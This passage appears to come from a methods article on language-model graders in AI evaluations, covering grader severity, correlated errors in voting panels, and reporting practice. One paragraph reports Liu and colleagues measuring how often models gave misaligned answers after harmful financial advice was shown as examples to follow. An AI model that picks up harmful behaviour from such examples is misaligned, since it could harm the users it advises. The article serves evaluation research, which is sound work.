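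The model also estimates cut points, which divide this scale into ratings from 1 to 10. Suppose the cut point between 6 and 7 is at 1. A transcript at position 1 then has a 50% chance of a rating of 7 or above. If a grader is one unit more severe, the transcript moves to position 0 and its chance falls to 27%. The grader effect accounts for this severity, so it doesn't distort the estimated difference between targets.

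Researchers can add a term to the statistical model for each pair of grader and target, to show whether a grader favors models from its own family, and another term to measure the effect of answer length. When there are many graders, researchers can also treat people and language models as two groups and estimate each group's average severity. The estimates for graders with few ratings then also use data from the rest of their group.

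The model can also explain low agreement. In one of Dubois and colleagues' simulated examples, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several raters, was below zero, which would normally suggest the ratings were useless. After they adjusted for each grader's severity, agreement was much higher. The graders had disagreed mostly because some were consistently harsher than others, which is easier to fix than random disagreement.

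The examples all use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how much it would change a published finding. The basic model also isn't enough for studying decisiveness, because its grader effect moves all of a grader's ratings in the same direction. To detect stretching, a researcher would have to give each grader its own slope or cut points. If every rater, including the people, shares a bias toward one target, the model will count that bias as part of the target's effect.

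### Why panels help less than expected

Another remedy is to use several graders and combine their verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present software with several voting rules, and the choice of rule affects the result. Suppose three graders each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, with independent errors:

| The panel flags a transcript when | Sensitivity | Specificity |
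|---|---|---|
| At least two graders flag it | 97% | 97% |
| All three flag it | 73% | 99.9% |
| Any of them flags it | 99.9% | 73% |

If the graders always make the same errors, every rule gives 90% for both, so the panel costs three times as much as a single grader without improving either figure.

Several votes from the same model can be worth little more than one. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, graders voted repeatedly on a set of deliberately tricky pairs of answers. The correlation between the errors in one model's votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The average of *k* votes whose errors have correlation *ρ* is as precise as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. Five votes from a Qwen3 model were therefore worth about 1.04 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax model about 1.3.

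For the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. This is weak evidence against panels, because a majority vote doesn't help graders that are usually wrong, even if their errors are independent. The better evidence is that panels of different models also gained less than they would have with independent errors. Those models all had the same prompt, which may have led them to the same mistakes.

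A researcher can measure how strongly the candidate graders' errors correlate on the labeled sample and prefer graders that make different mistakes. Panels still help average out differences in severity, and the transcripts a panel disagrees on are good ones for people to check.

### What to report

Readers need enough information to judge whether the choice of grader affected the result. For an invented study that uses the worked case, a report could include:

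| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidates tried | Four models with two prompts each |
| Selection rule | Highest correlation with human labels on 150 transcripts, fixed before grading the study's transcripts |
| Rating distributions | The number of transcripts at each rating from 1 to 10, and the number of "cannot assess" answers, for each target |
| Errors at the cut-off | Sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.9, from 200 other labeled transcripts |
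| Result with the chosen grader | 20% observed, 12.5% corrected, with a 95% interval from 5% to 20% |
| Result with a rejected grader | 30.5% observed, 14% corrected |

The candidates should include prompts and scales that the researcher abandoned early, because those were also chances to select a result. The distributions let readers see bunching, stretching and ratings that fall exactly on the cut-off. Publishing the individual ratings is even better because other researchers can then try a different cut-off.

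The report should also explain how the program handled replies it couldn't read. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, pairs of graders debated their verdicts, and final accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But the program counted unreadable first replies as votes for answer A and didn't record how many it had counted this way, so the paper doesn't attribute the improvement to the debate.

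The most informative rejected grader is usually the runner-up, or the one with the narrowest spread if spread influenced the choice. Liu and colleagues did something similar by having GPT-5.5 re-score some of their answers. When harmful financial advice appeared as examples to follow, the misalignment rate was 40.0% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader and 42.9% with GPT-5.5. When the same advice appeared as documents to consult, the rates were 0% and 1.6%. The difference between the two conditions didn't depend on which of these graders they used, although both graders could have missed the same cases.

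In the invented study, the two observed rates differ by more than 10 points, but the corrected rates are close, so most of the disagreement came from errors that the correction could remove. If the corrected rates were also far apart, the researcher should report both and have people label a sample of the transcripts on which the graders disagreed.
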